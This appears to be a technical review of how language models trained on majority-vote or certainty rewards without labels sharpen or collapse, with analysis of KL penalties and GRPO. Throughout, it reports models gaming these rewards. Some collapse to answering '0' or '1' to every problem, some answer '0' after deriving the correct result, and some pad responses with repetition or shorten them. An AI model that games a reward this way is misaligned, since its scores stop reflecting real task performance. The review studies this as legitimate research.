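A rollout scores well if the policy assigns high probability to its wording, whether or not its final answer matches any other rollout's. Like a vote among rollouts, this reward comes from the current policy and changes with it. The result therefore supports the general idea that such rewards make a policy's likely outputs even more likely, but it comes from one small model and doesn't test the drift equation.

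The three exceptions fit the same idea. On the two problems that the model learned to solve, its greedy answer was wrong at first, but the rollout with the highest reward was usually right. Picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely response overall, so the greedy answer can differ from the answer in the most likely response. Training reinforced the answer that the reward favored, and the greedy answer changed to match. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect answers.

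### Sharpening

*Sharpening* is the usual name for this concentration of probability on answers that the policy already favoured. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define it as any process that tilts a base model toward responses with a higher *self-reward*, a score of the model's certainty computed from the base model alone. A fully sharpened model gives the response

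π̂(q) ≈ the response y that maximises r_self(y | q; π_base)

They reserve the term *sharpening mechanism* for the further claim that the responses a model is most certain of are also its best. The first claim describes what training does, but this one is empirical and can be true of one problem and false of another.

Huang, Block and colleagues argue that a model can improve without receiving new information because the information is already in the model, but extracting it takes a lot of computation. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every model and prompt. Training does this search in advance and stores the result in the model's parameters.

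To test whether a model's certainty indicates correctness, researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest self-reward. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding. On MATH problems, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct responses had noticeably higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones. Certainty was a useful guide to correctness on average, though not on every problem.

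The self-reward of Huang, Block and colleagues comes from a frozen base model, so its target stays fixed throughout training. An agreement reward instead takes its target from a vote among the current policy's answers. If bad luck or an update on another problem puts a new answer in the lead, a frozen self-reward still favours the old answer, while the vote switches to the new one and reinforces it.

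A fixed target doesn't guarantee good results either. He et al. collected eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, took one vote per problem to determine the rewards, and then made 1,024 updates with those rewards. The voting reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The test was deliberately extreme because the policy kept learning from rollouts by a much earlier version of itself, so wrong votes may explain only part of the fall.

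### Whether sharpening is reward hacking

Zhang, Yao and colleagues call convergence on a wrong answer reward hacking, which fits the usual definition because the reward can rise while accuracy falls. In the two-answer model with three rollouts, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is the same for p as for 1 − p, so a policy that is wrong 95% of the time earns the same 0.95 as one that is right 95% of the time. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and training reduces it to 0.05, the average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.95 while accuracy falls from 40% to 5%.

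One could reasonably object to calling this reward hacking. The agent in the racing game found a way to score that its designers hadn't foreseen, whereas a policy that sharpens toward 78 is only giving its most common answer more often. A misprint in an answer key would have the same effect, and most people would call that a labelling error. A rising agreement reward isn't suspicious in itself either. Wilson and colleagues found that it rose almost as fast in a run trained on true labels as in the run trained on agreement, because the two rewards are the same wherever the majority is correct.

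The definition concerns results, though, and doesn't require the policy to find a new trick. On a single problem with a wrong leading answer, sharpening counts as reward hacking. For a whole training run, the term fits only when the accuracy lost on some problems outweighs the accuracy gained on others. In the example where the leading answer is correct on 70 of 100 problems, reward and accuracy rise together, so it would be misleading to call the result reward hacking. When the leading answer is correct on only 45, the term fits because reward rises while accuracy falls.

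Even then the damage is limited, because accuracy can't fall far below that of the initial vote if the problems don't affect one another. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem is a much clearer case of hacking. On most of those problems, that answer was not the most common one to begin with, so sharpening the policy on each problem separately could not have produced this result.

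## How training on many problems ends in one answer for all

A policy can earn the full agreement reward on every problem in two ways. It can settle on a separate answer for each problem, as in sharpening, or it can ignore the questions and always give the same answer. Either way, every rollout matches the majority and earns 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the objective rewards consistency regardless of correctness, so always giving the same answer is an optimal policy. Several models have ended up doing this in long runs on large training sets.

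### What the collapse looks like

Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. After the peak at 400 to 600 steps, the agreement reward jumped, the average per-token divergence from the base model rose sharply, and accuracy on held-out problems fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with near-random tokens and a 1 in the answer box. The run's small KL penalty didn't prevent this.

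At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most 9,600 of DAPO's 17,398 problems by the peak. The decline began before it had finished one pass through the training set, so repeated practice on the same wrong pseudo-labels can't explain it. On the easier MATH training set, the same model collapsed only after more than two full passes. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems cause an earlier collapse because becoming consistent is much easier than learning to solve them. Qwen3-14B-Base, which has twice as many parameters, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

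Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, on a problem about preparing a sucrose solution with 100 g of water, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose, but wrote 0 in the answer box and received the full reward. It also received the full reward on a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel, where it derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0.

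The vote depends only on the final answer, so the reward does nothing to preserve the reasoning before it. In the DAPO run the reasoning broke down, while in these two responses it stayed intact but the model didn't use it for the final answer. Two responses are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a collapsed policy may still be able to solve problems it answers wrongly.

Ye and colleagues tracked the collapse by counting the different final answers in each training batch. The count dropped rapidly as validation accuracy fell, until the model gave the same answer to every problem, within and across batches. They attribute this to direct reinforcement of the answer tokens. Making one number more likely in the answer box, whatever the question, raises agreement without changing the reasoning. The zeros in the science run fit this explanation well. The near-random text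 in the DAPO run fits less well, because training had also changed the tokens before the answer in that run.

### Measures that reveal it

The agreement reward can't distinguish a collapsed policy from one that has settled on the correct answers. He and colleagues therefore compare it with three quantities computed from ground-truth labels:

- *Label accuracy* is the share of problems on which the majority answer is correct.
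- *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that receive the same reward as they would have received with the true label.
- The *ground-truth reward* is the share of rollouts that are correct. If the agreement reward rises while this falls, the policy is hacking the reward.

The table applies these measures to groups of eight rollouts on the prime-number problem, where the correct answer is 77.

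| Answers in the group | Majority correct? | Reward accuracy | Agreement reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 77s, two 78s, one 60 | Yes | 100% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Two 78s, one 77, five other numbers | No | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Eight 1s | No | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The middle row shows a "Lucky Hit", where reward accuracy stays fairly high even though the majority answer is wrong. This cannot happen when all the rollouts agree, so the reward accuracy of a fully collapsed policy is the share of problems for which its constant answer happens to be right.

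All three measures need labels, but a small labelled sample is enough to estimate them. Without labels, the warning signs are a sudden jump in the agreement reward or the KL divergence, and a drop in the number of different answers per batch. This drop is the most specific sign, because ordinary sharpening also raises the reward and the divergence but leaves different problems with different answers.

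### The rise and fall, and the size of the training set

He and colleagues used these measures to track Qwen3-1.7B-Base as it trained on DAPO, with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Early on, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true labels on three sets of competition problems. As training continued, the agreement reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy fell.

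He and colleagues then looked for settings that would prevent the collapse, but the settings mainly changed its timing. With 32 rollouts per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted for a full pass through the data, about 270 steps. Splitting each batch into 64 separate updates made the model collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used rewards computed from an outdated policy. Even with all the stabilising settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

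They conclude that the rise and fall may be a fundamental limitation that better engineering can't remove. Their experiment with smaller training sets suggests an exception. They trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 problems to 16,384, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

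Every run had the same number of updates, but with 32 problems the model trained on each one 600 times, while with 16,384 it trained on most of them only once. Repetition seems to have protected the policy. Shafayat and colleagues saw similar stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that with only a few problems, the rollouts for each one soon all give the same answer and the reward provides no further signal, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still differ.

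The boundary between 128 and 512 problems is not a general rule, and a different model, a different mix of problems or a longer run could move it. Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 older AIME problems for ten passes, about 570 steps, and the model did as well as when trained on true labels.

He and colleagues explain the stable runs as localised overfitting, in which the model becomes more confident about a few specific problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the reference model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that divergence on 512. This is suggestive, but a collapse itself moves the policy away from the reference model, so the larger divergence could as easily be a result of the collapse as a cause.

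The figure of 0.057 has no stated unit, but it is probably an average per token. The accompanying formula compares the probabilities of whole responses, and 0.057 looks too small for that. The divergence between whole responses is at least as large as the divergence between the final answers they contain. If a policy goes from giving an answer half the time to always giving it, the answers alone contribute ln 2, or 0.69. For the total to be only 0.057, the policy would have needed to give that answer about 94% of the time before training. If the figure is per token, the total divergence for a response of 1,000 tokens would be about 57.

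### Why more problems can make training less stable

Ding's proposed explanation for the effect of dataset size starts from the fact that a network uses the same parameters for every problem. Some parameter changes mainly affect one problem, while others push all the answers the same way, for example by making the number 1 more likely in every answer box.

In the simplest version, each of N problems has two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A on problem i, written z in the single-problem analysis, now have two parts:

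zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, v is shared by all the problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. Training draws problems at random, so any one problem supplies only 1/N of the training signal. Its own parameter receives only that share, while the shared parameter receives the signal from every problem. The average update is

change in zᵢ = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

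where η is the step size and F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the single-problem drift under a vote of three. The first term sharpens the problem toward its own leading answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term moves all the problems together and doesn't shrink.

Suppose the model answers A with probability 0.62 on half the problems and B with the same probability on the other half. The pushes on v from the two halves cancel, and the model becomes more confident in its answer to each problem separately. But rollouts are random, so v soon acquires a slight bias, say toward A. The probability of A rises to 0.65 on the first half, and the probability of B falls to 0.60 on the second. In this range, a problem's push on v grows with the model's confidence in its answer, so the A problems now push with a strength of 0.067 and the B problems with 0.047. The difference increases the bias toward A.

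This feedback works only until the leading answer on each problem reaches a probability of about 0.79, because the push from a problem weakens after that. Beyond that point, a small bias toward A weakens the push from problems where A leads and strengthens the push from problems where B leads, so the bias shrinks.

The problems keep their different answers if they settle before the shared bias grows large enough to flip those that lean the other way. Otherwise, they all end with the same answer. Doubling the number of problems halves the speed at which each one settles but doesn't change the growth rate of the bias, so the bias has twice as long to grow. The DAPO run that declined during its first pass resembles the extreme case, in which the bias brings all the problems to the same answer before any of them is repeated.

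### The critical number of problems

By the time the problems leave the undecided range, the bias has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

Λ = λ²NG and G = ln[F* / F(a)]

Here a is the size of the log-odds at the start, F(a) is the drift at that point, and F* is the largest value the drift can take, about 0.096. If δ is the size of the initial random bias, collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

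N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

For a starting probability of 0.62, a is 0.5 and F(a) is 0.058, so G is 0.514. With λ = 0.1, the bias grows 1.7-fold with 100 problems and 171-fold with 1,000. Ding estimated from simulations that collapse begins when Λ reaches about 2.64, or 14-fold growth. The critical number of problems is then 2.64/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 514.

In simulations with these settings, the critical number was 536. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the value of 2.64 came from a set of simulations that included these. The resemblance to the boundary that He and colleagues found is a coincidence, because the critical number depends on λ, which nobody has measured in a language model. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the simulated critical number from 5,750 to 60.

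The simulations do support the form of the equation. They sampled answers, took votes and updated the parameters as real training would, starting with the correct answer in the lead on 80% of the problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80% while the agreement reward rose. Above it, the reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Changing the batch size from 8 to 128 only raised the critical number from 355 to 765, and GRPO gave almost the same result as the plain policy gradient. When every problem started above the 0.79 threshold, none of the answers changed, even in runs up to ten times as long.

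Shared parameters can also protect a policy from collapse. Training on one problem may make the policy more confident in its existing answers to others, so that all the problems leave the undecided range sooner. In the example with λ = 0.1, adding such a link with a strength of 0.05 prevented collapse in every simulation, even with 32,768 problems.

### Tests on a small network

Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. It had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels, then with majority votes alone. One version didn't collapse in any of six runs on 16 problems, but it collapsed in all six runs on 512 or more.

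A second version removed the shared direction. It processed each input twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other. Swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, so the subtraction suits the task, and it cancels any bias common to all inputs. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added a common bias back to the network. When the bias had at least as strong an effect as a problem's own update, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because changing the suspected cause changed the outcome.

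Predicting collapse in advance was much harder. A simulation based on measurements of each network before the label-free training was right in 71% of cases, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. The simulation ranked the networks by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they collapsed. In some networks, this was partly because the links between problems changed substantially during training, while the theory assumes they are fixed. The links changed much less in another network, but it still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although its initial measurements implied almost no growth of the shared bias. Ding suggests that other shared directions or a chance imbalance in the initial answers may have contributed there, but didn't test the two separately.

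None of these tests used a pretrained language model, and some results from pretrained models are hard to reconcile with the theory. In the small network, raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, made collapse more common because it left more problems undecided. But He and colleagues found that raising it to 1.2 kept Qwen3-1.7B-Base stable for longer, while lowering it to 0.8 or 0.6 destabilised training quickly.

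The results on group size also seem to conflict. In the simulations, increasing the rollouts per problem from three to 16 raised the critical number of problems to 1,557, which makes collapse less likely. In the language model, more rollouts made collapse happen sooner. These results may be compatible, because larger groups speed up the whole process and He and colleagues compared runs over a fixed number of steps. The conflict over temperature is harder to resolve.

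### How certainty rewards fail

One would expect a reward based on final answers to produce a single constant answer. Rewards based on the policy's certainty about its tokens can be exploited in different ways, as He and colleagues found when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with several such rewards.

One such reward is the probability of the whole response, which falls with every extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. The model learned to write very short answers. He and colleagues expect averaging over the tokens to mostly fix this.

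Averaging creates a different weakness, however. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so adding more of it improves the average. With both entropy-based rewards, the model padded its responses with repetitive text during training. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 900 repeated tokens with an average of −0.01, the score improves to −0.059, although the solution hasn't changed.

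Self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, lasted much longer. Like majority voting, it degraded slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data, but it also improved the model less. In the runs by Rahman et al., however, self-certainty collapsed on every model and subject they tried, after about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. He et al. had tuned the training settings separately for each reward, which may explain some of the difference.

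### Which models last longer

Models differ in how long they can train on their own votes. In experiments by He and colleagues, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to nearly zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size that had learned from worked reasoning, stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version fine-tuned on example responses improved at first but later collapsed.

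Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had mixed effects. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the maximum agreement reward by step 180, much like the base model. Among the Llama models, however, the instruction-tuned one lasted longest. Larger models were no safer, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues suggest that a larger model's extra capacity makes it more sensitive to noisy rewards, but they didn't test this.

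They turned these differences into a diagnostic, the *Model Collapse Step*, which is the first training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training with true labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. These runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with labels. A developer could therefore use short runs to choose a base model, although seven models is a small sample for establishing a correlation.

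Reward accuracy, as He and colleagues define it, requires ground-truth labels, because it compares each reward with the one the true answer would have given. They describe the diagnostic as needing no such labels, although only the training needs none. The 1% threshold can also miss a collapse. If the constant answer is correct for 2% of the problems, reward accuracy never drops below 2%.

Rahman and colleagues trace the differences between models to what they learned before reinforcement learning. Of the models they compared under majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, improved without a later collapse. To test whether earlier training was responsible, they prepared several versions of Llama-3.2-3B, some with further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the models on the same 43,500 problems, using either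 full reasoning traces or only the final solutions.

Majority-vote training then substantially improved only the models that had learned from reasoning traces, and it improved them most when they had also received the extra pretraining. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on solutions alone didn't help, and neither did starting from Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to *reasoning faithfulness*, the degree to which the steps in a response support its final answer. They used another language model to judge faithfulness and found that fine-tuning on reasoning traces increased it. On mathematics, the original Llama model often gave correct answers that its reasoning didn't justify. When trained with true labels on only eight problems, it neared its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but improved much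 less on other problems. Its responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety can't explain its poor results.

The zeros in the science run are an extreme case of unfaithful reasoning, because the model derived 68.4 g and then answered 0. If a model's final answer depends closely on its reasoning, giving the same answer to every question should be harder to learn, because training would first have to break that dependence. This would explain why the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces did better under majority voting. But learning from traces also changed the length of their responses and how much mathematics they had practised, so the experiment can't show that faithfulness made the difference.

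## What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The DAPO run that ended in near-random text had a KL penalty throughout, with a β of 0.001. A stronger penalty might have prevented this. How strong it would have to be, and how much learning it would prevent, depends on how much each way of raising the reward increases the KL divergence from the reference model.

### Why developers penalise drift

Reinforcement learning algorithms limited KL divergence before anyone used them to train chatbots. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that these limits keep a policy close to the one that collected the training data, because estimates of each action's advantage become unreliable far from that data. A 2019 method by Jaques and colleagues also used such limits. Lambert traces the penalty on language models back to work on dialogue agents, well before large language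 models became popular.

Training on human preferences gave the penalty a second purpose. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses and makes larger errors on text unlike them. The penalty keeps the policy producing text that the reward model still scores roughly correctly. Ziegler and colleagues, who helped introduce this kind of training for language models, adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

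Experiments support this reasoning. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that true performance starts to fall if a policy trained on an imperfect reward model diverges too far from the reference model. In an earlier test described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other.

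This argument needs adapting for an agreement reward, which has no training data of its own. Agreement among the reference model's answers indicates correctness to the extent that its wrong answers differ from one another while its correct answers coincide. Training can destroy that pattern by making the wrong answers coincide too. A penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model preserves whatever link between agreement and correctness existed at the start, even on problems where that link was weak or reversed.

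### The best policy under the penalty

For a single question, the penalised objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises it in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

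r(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert gets the same result by rewriting the objective as β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so there is only one best policy.

Two responses with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

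Under a majority vote, every response with the winning answer has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. If the reference model gives the winning answer with probability p, then, as He and colleagues show, the best policy gives it with probability

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This adds 1/β to the answer's log-odds. Suppose the leading answer is wrong and has a reference probability of 0.4, while the correct answer has 0.3.

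| β | Leading answer (wrong) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.00003 |

A large β slows the shift toward the wrong answer, but no value of β makes the correct answer more likely than it was in the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001. With either value, the optimal policy would give the wrong answer almost every time.

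These figures assume that the pseudo-label never changes, that training on this question is independent of training on other questions, and that training reaches the best policy. They also use the raw reward of 0 or 1, which GRPO does not.

### How GRPO weakens the penalty

GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation but does not rescale the KL penalty. In a large group, the standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the rewarded answer. Dividing the reward by this number has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by it. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy approaches certainty. The effective β is 0.49 times the nominal one when P is 0.4, but only 0.1 times when P is 0.99.

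Small groups limit this effect, because a group of eight that isn't unanimous can be split seven to one at most. With groups of eight, the effective β is about 54% of the nominal value when P is one half, and approaches 38% as P approaches 1. In the example with a reference probability of 0.4 and a β of 1, the balance point moves from 0.64 to about 0.86.

The reward can outweigh the KL penalty even when the policy is nearly certain of an answer. At a probability of 0.999, more than 99% of groups of eight are unanimous and provide no reward signal, so only the penalty acts on them. But in the occasional split group, the lone dissenter has an advantage of −2.65, and on average these groups outweigh the penalty until the answer's log-odds have risen by about 2.65/β. With a β of 0.04, that is a rise of 66, which makes the answer practically certain. Ye and colleagues describe a fully collapsed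 policy as a state that training can't leave, because the reward gradient is zero there, but their argument ignores the penalty's gradient.

### What each exploit costs

Sharpening each problem separately and giving one universal answer both earn the full agreement reward, but the penalty charges them differently.

If a policy puts all its probability on an answer that has probability p under the reference model, its KL divergence from the reference is at least −ln p *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence equals this minimum when the policy keeps the relative probabilities of all the responses that lead to that answer. Any further change to the distribution of wording or reasoning increases the divergence.

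| Final policy | Reference probability | KL cost (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.04 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the leading answer | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.037 | 0.0009 |
| Always the universal answer | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.28 | 0.007 |

If about 40% of rollouts earn the reward at the start, either exploit raises the average reward by about 0.6. For sharpening, this gain exceeds the KL penalty when β is below about 0.65. For the universal answer, it does so only when β is below about 0.087. Between these values, the penalty makes the universal answer worse than not training, but sharpening is still better than not training.

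GRPO's normalisation raises these thresholds. With large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p rather than p, and raising p from 0.4 to 1 increases that quantity by 1.77. The universal answer then improves the penalised objective when β is below roughly 0.26.

Sharpening and the alternative tie without a penalty, but sharpening leads by about 6β at any positive β. That lead is 0.24 when β is 0.04 and 0.006 when β is 0.001. This is the strongest argument for using a penalty when there are no labels, because sharpening is much less harmful than the alternative.

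Training may still reach the worse exploit, because a difference of 0.006 in the final objective may do little to stop the feedback through shared parameters that Ding describes. The penalty for a universal answer also depends on that answer's probability under the reference model. Small whole numbers such as 0 and 1 are common answers to mathematics problems, so they probably incur a smaller penalty than most.

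The KL penalty does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct. If a policy always gives a wrong answer that has a reference probability of 0.4, the penalty is 0.92 nats. If the correct answer has a reference probability of 0.05, the penalty for always giving it is larger, at 3.0 nats.

### Changing only the final answer

Ye and colleagues argue that a policy can collapse while incurring only a small KL penalty. GRPO applies the penalty at every token, so a policy that changes its reasoning incurs it at many positions, while one that changes only the number in the answer box incurs it at one or two. They conclude in a lemma that training will tend to concentrate the change in the answer tokens. Their argument is verbal, and they do not estimate the size of the penalties.

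As a rough estimate, suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, with a one-token answer. If the reference model would give the universal answer with probability 0.001 after any reasoning, always giving that answer adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. Changing the reasoning by an average of 0.05 nats per token would add 50. The change in the answer would also be hard to see in training logs, which often report the average divergence per token. That average would rise by only 0.007, even though every answer had changed.

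But the reference model's probability for an answer usually depends heavily on the reasoning before it. In the sucrose problem, after writing "68.4 g", the reference model might give a final answer of 0 a probability of one in a million. Answering 0 anyway would add 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. With a β of 0.04, the penalty would be 0.55, nearly as large as the gain of 0.6.

A policy can sometimes collapse to the answer 0 with less KL divergence by changing its reasoning than by changing only the answer. Suppose one reference response in a thousand makes a mistake that leads to 0. A policy that always reasons like those responses has a total divergence of 6.9 nats, however long they are, because it only has to choose the mistaken path and can then continue as the reference model would. Changing the answer alone never produces less divergence than copying the responses that already lead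 to it. This also weakens a companion lemma by Ye and colleagues, which holds that collapsing through the reasoning produces divergence proportional to the reasoning's length. The lemma is true only if the policy keeps departing from the reference model throughout.

The answer-token lemma therefore better explains which policies are easy to reach by gradient descent than which policy has the lowest KL penalty. Making one token more likely everywhere takes a simpler change to the parameters than learning a different mistake for every problem. The penalty should resist this shortcut best in models whose answers depend closely on their reasoning, because a mismatched answer incurs the largest penalty in those models. But β must be large enough for the penalty to matter. Ye and colleagues used 0.005, at which even 13.8 nats reduces the reward by only 0.07, and their majority-vote run converged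 on the answer 1.

Gibberish should be much easier to prevent. If near-random text adds 2 nats of KL divergence per token, a 500-token response adds 1,000 nats. Even with a β of 0.001, the penalty is 1, which is more than the policy could gain from the agreement reward. Yet the DAPO run used that β and still ended in near-random text. Either training didn't follow the objective to its best policy, or the penalty that the software computed from samples had a weaker effect than the formula implies.

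### When the anchor moves with the policy

He et al. prove that majority-vote training drives the leading answer's probability to 1 even with a KL penalty in the objective. The formula for the best policy keeps this probability below 1 for any positive β. The results differ because He et al. measure the penalty from a different reference policy than the formula does.

At step k, the leading answer has probability pₖ, and the penalised objective has its best value at

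p*ₖ₊₁ = pₖ e^(1/β) / (pₖ e^(1/β) + 1 − pₖ)

One gradient update covers only a fraction η of the distance:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + η(p*ₖ₊₁ − pₖ)

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that η never falls below some positive minimum. The remaining gap, 1 − p, then shrinks toward zero. Once it is small, each step multiplies it by about

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

If every update reached its target, this factor would be e^(−1/β), the rate in the theorem. When updates are partial and β is small, the factor is almost exactly 1 − η, so β hardly affects the speed.

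The formula for the target uses pₖ, the current policy's probability, where a formula with a fixed reference model would use the original p. The KL penalty at each step therefore measures drift from the policy the previous step produced. The theorem's result depends on this, although He et al. don't list it among the assumptions. With a β of 1 and updates that reach their targets, the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 in five steps. With a fixed reference model, it rises to 0.64 on the first step and stays there.

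The theorem therefore describes a constraint on the size of each step, much like clipping, rather than on total drift. Resetting the reference model at intervals, as DeepSeek did, falls between the two. The correction makes little difference at commonly used values of β. With a fixed reference model and a β of 0.04, the limit is about two parts in a hundred billion below 1.

### A fixed anchor and a changing vote

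A fixed reference model doesn't fix the pseudo-label, because the vote still follows the current policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simpler case, in which a checker makes errors at fixed rates. The outcome depends on one number:

J = (chance of rewarding a correct response) − (chance of rewarding an incorrect one)

Without a KL penalty, training eliminates incorrect answers if J is positive and correct answers if J is negative. With a penalty toward a fixed reference model, the policy settles between these extremes. The penalty changes how far the policy moves but not the direction, so incorrect answers end up less common than in the reference model if J is positive, more common if J is negative, and equally common if J is zero.

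Rad and colleagues also conclude that even a tiny β prevents total collapse. When J is negative and β is small, they estimate that correct answers keep a share of about

(β/c) ln(c/β)

where c combines factors such as the step size and J. With c equal to 1 and a β of 0.04, this leaves correct answers with 13%. The formula for the best policy leaves them almost nothing at that β if the wrong answer always earns the reward.

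The gap arises because Rad and colleagues model the reward as an ordinary gradient step, which slows down as an answer nears certainty, but model the penalty as a *natural gradient* step, which corrects for part of that slowdown. The penalty therefore looks much stronger near collapse than it would if they modeled both the same way. They ran their experiments with β set to zero, so the experiments don't test this estimate.

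Their framework is still useful for a vote. With two possible answers and three rollouts, J works out as 2q − 1, where q is the current probability of the correct answer. This is the factor that multiplied the update in Ding's equation. Adding a penalty toward a fixed reference model, and treating both forces as ordinary gradient steps, gives a balance when

2q − 1 = β (log-odds of q − log-odds of q_ref)

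Rad and colleagues prove that fixed error rates lead to a single resting point. A vote can have two, because J changes as the policy does. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and β is 0.1. The policy can then settle at a probability above 0.999 or below 0.001 of giving the correct answer. The tipping point between them is about 0.475, compared with 0.5 without the penalty. A few unlucky votes could still push the policy below the tipping point, and the penalty would not bring it back.

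At a β of 0.35, the lower resting point disappears, and the policy settles at a probability of about 0.95 on the correct answer from any starting point. In this example, a strong enough penalty preserves most of the benefit of sharpening and also reverses chance drift toward the wrong answer. But if the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4, the same penalty pulls the policy back to the wrong answer just as reliably.

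Larger groups make the vote more decisive, so they need a larger β for the same protection. These calculations omit GRPO's normalisation, and including it would raise the required β further.

### How much drift is safe

A small enough divergence guarantees that little can go wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of D nats differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability they give to any event, such as answering correctly. If the divergence over whole responses is at most 0.02 nats, accuracy can't fall more than 10 percentage points below the reference model's, whatever the reward measures.

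Accuracy can't rise by more than 10 points either. A limit this tight rules out most of what developers want from training. In the earlier example, where the leading answer has a reference probability of 0.4, limiting its rise to 10 points would take a β of about 2.5 with the raw reward, roughly 60 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

Kwa and colleagues show that for some rewards, a KL penalty doesn't provide even this protection. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Their main theorem is that for any *heavy-tailed* reward, one whose extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

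A policy can raise its average reward while diverging little from the reference model by very occasionally producing a response with an extreme reward. Suppose the reference model has a 1/t² chance of producing a response with a reward above t. If a policy raises this chance to 10/t, those responses add at least 10 to its average reward. When t is 10,000, the policy needs one such response in a thousand, and the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats. When t is a million, the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model and has essentially the same true value, but its measured reward is far higher.

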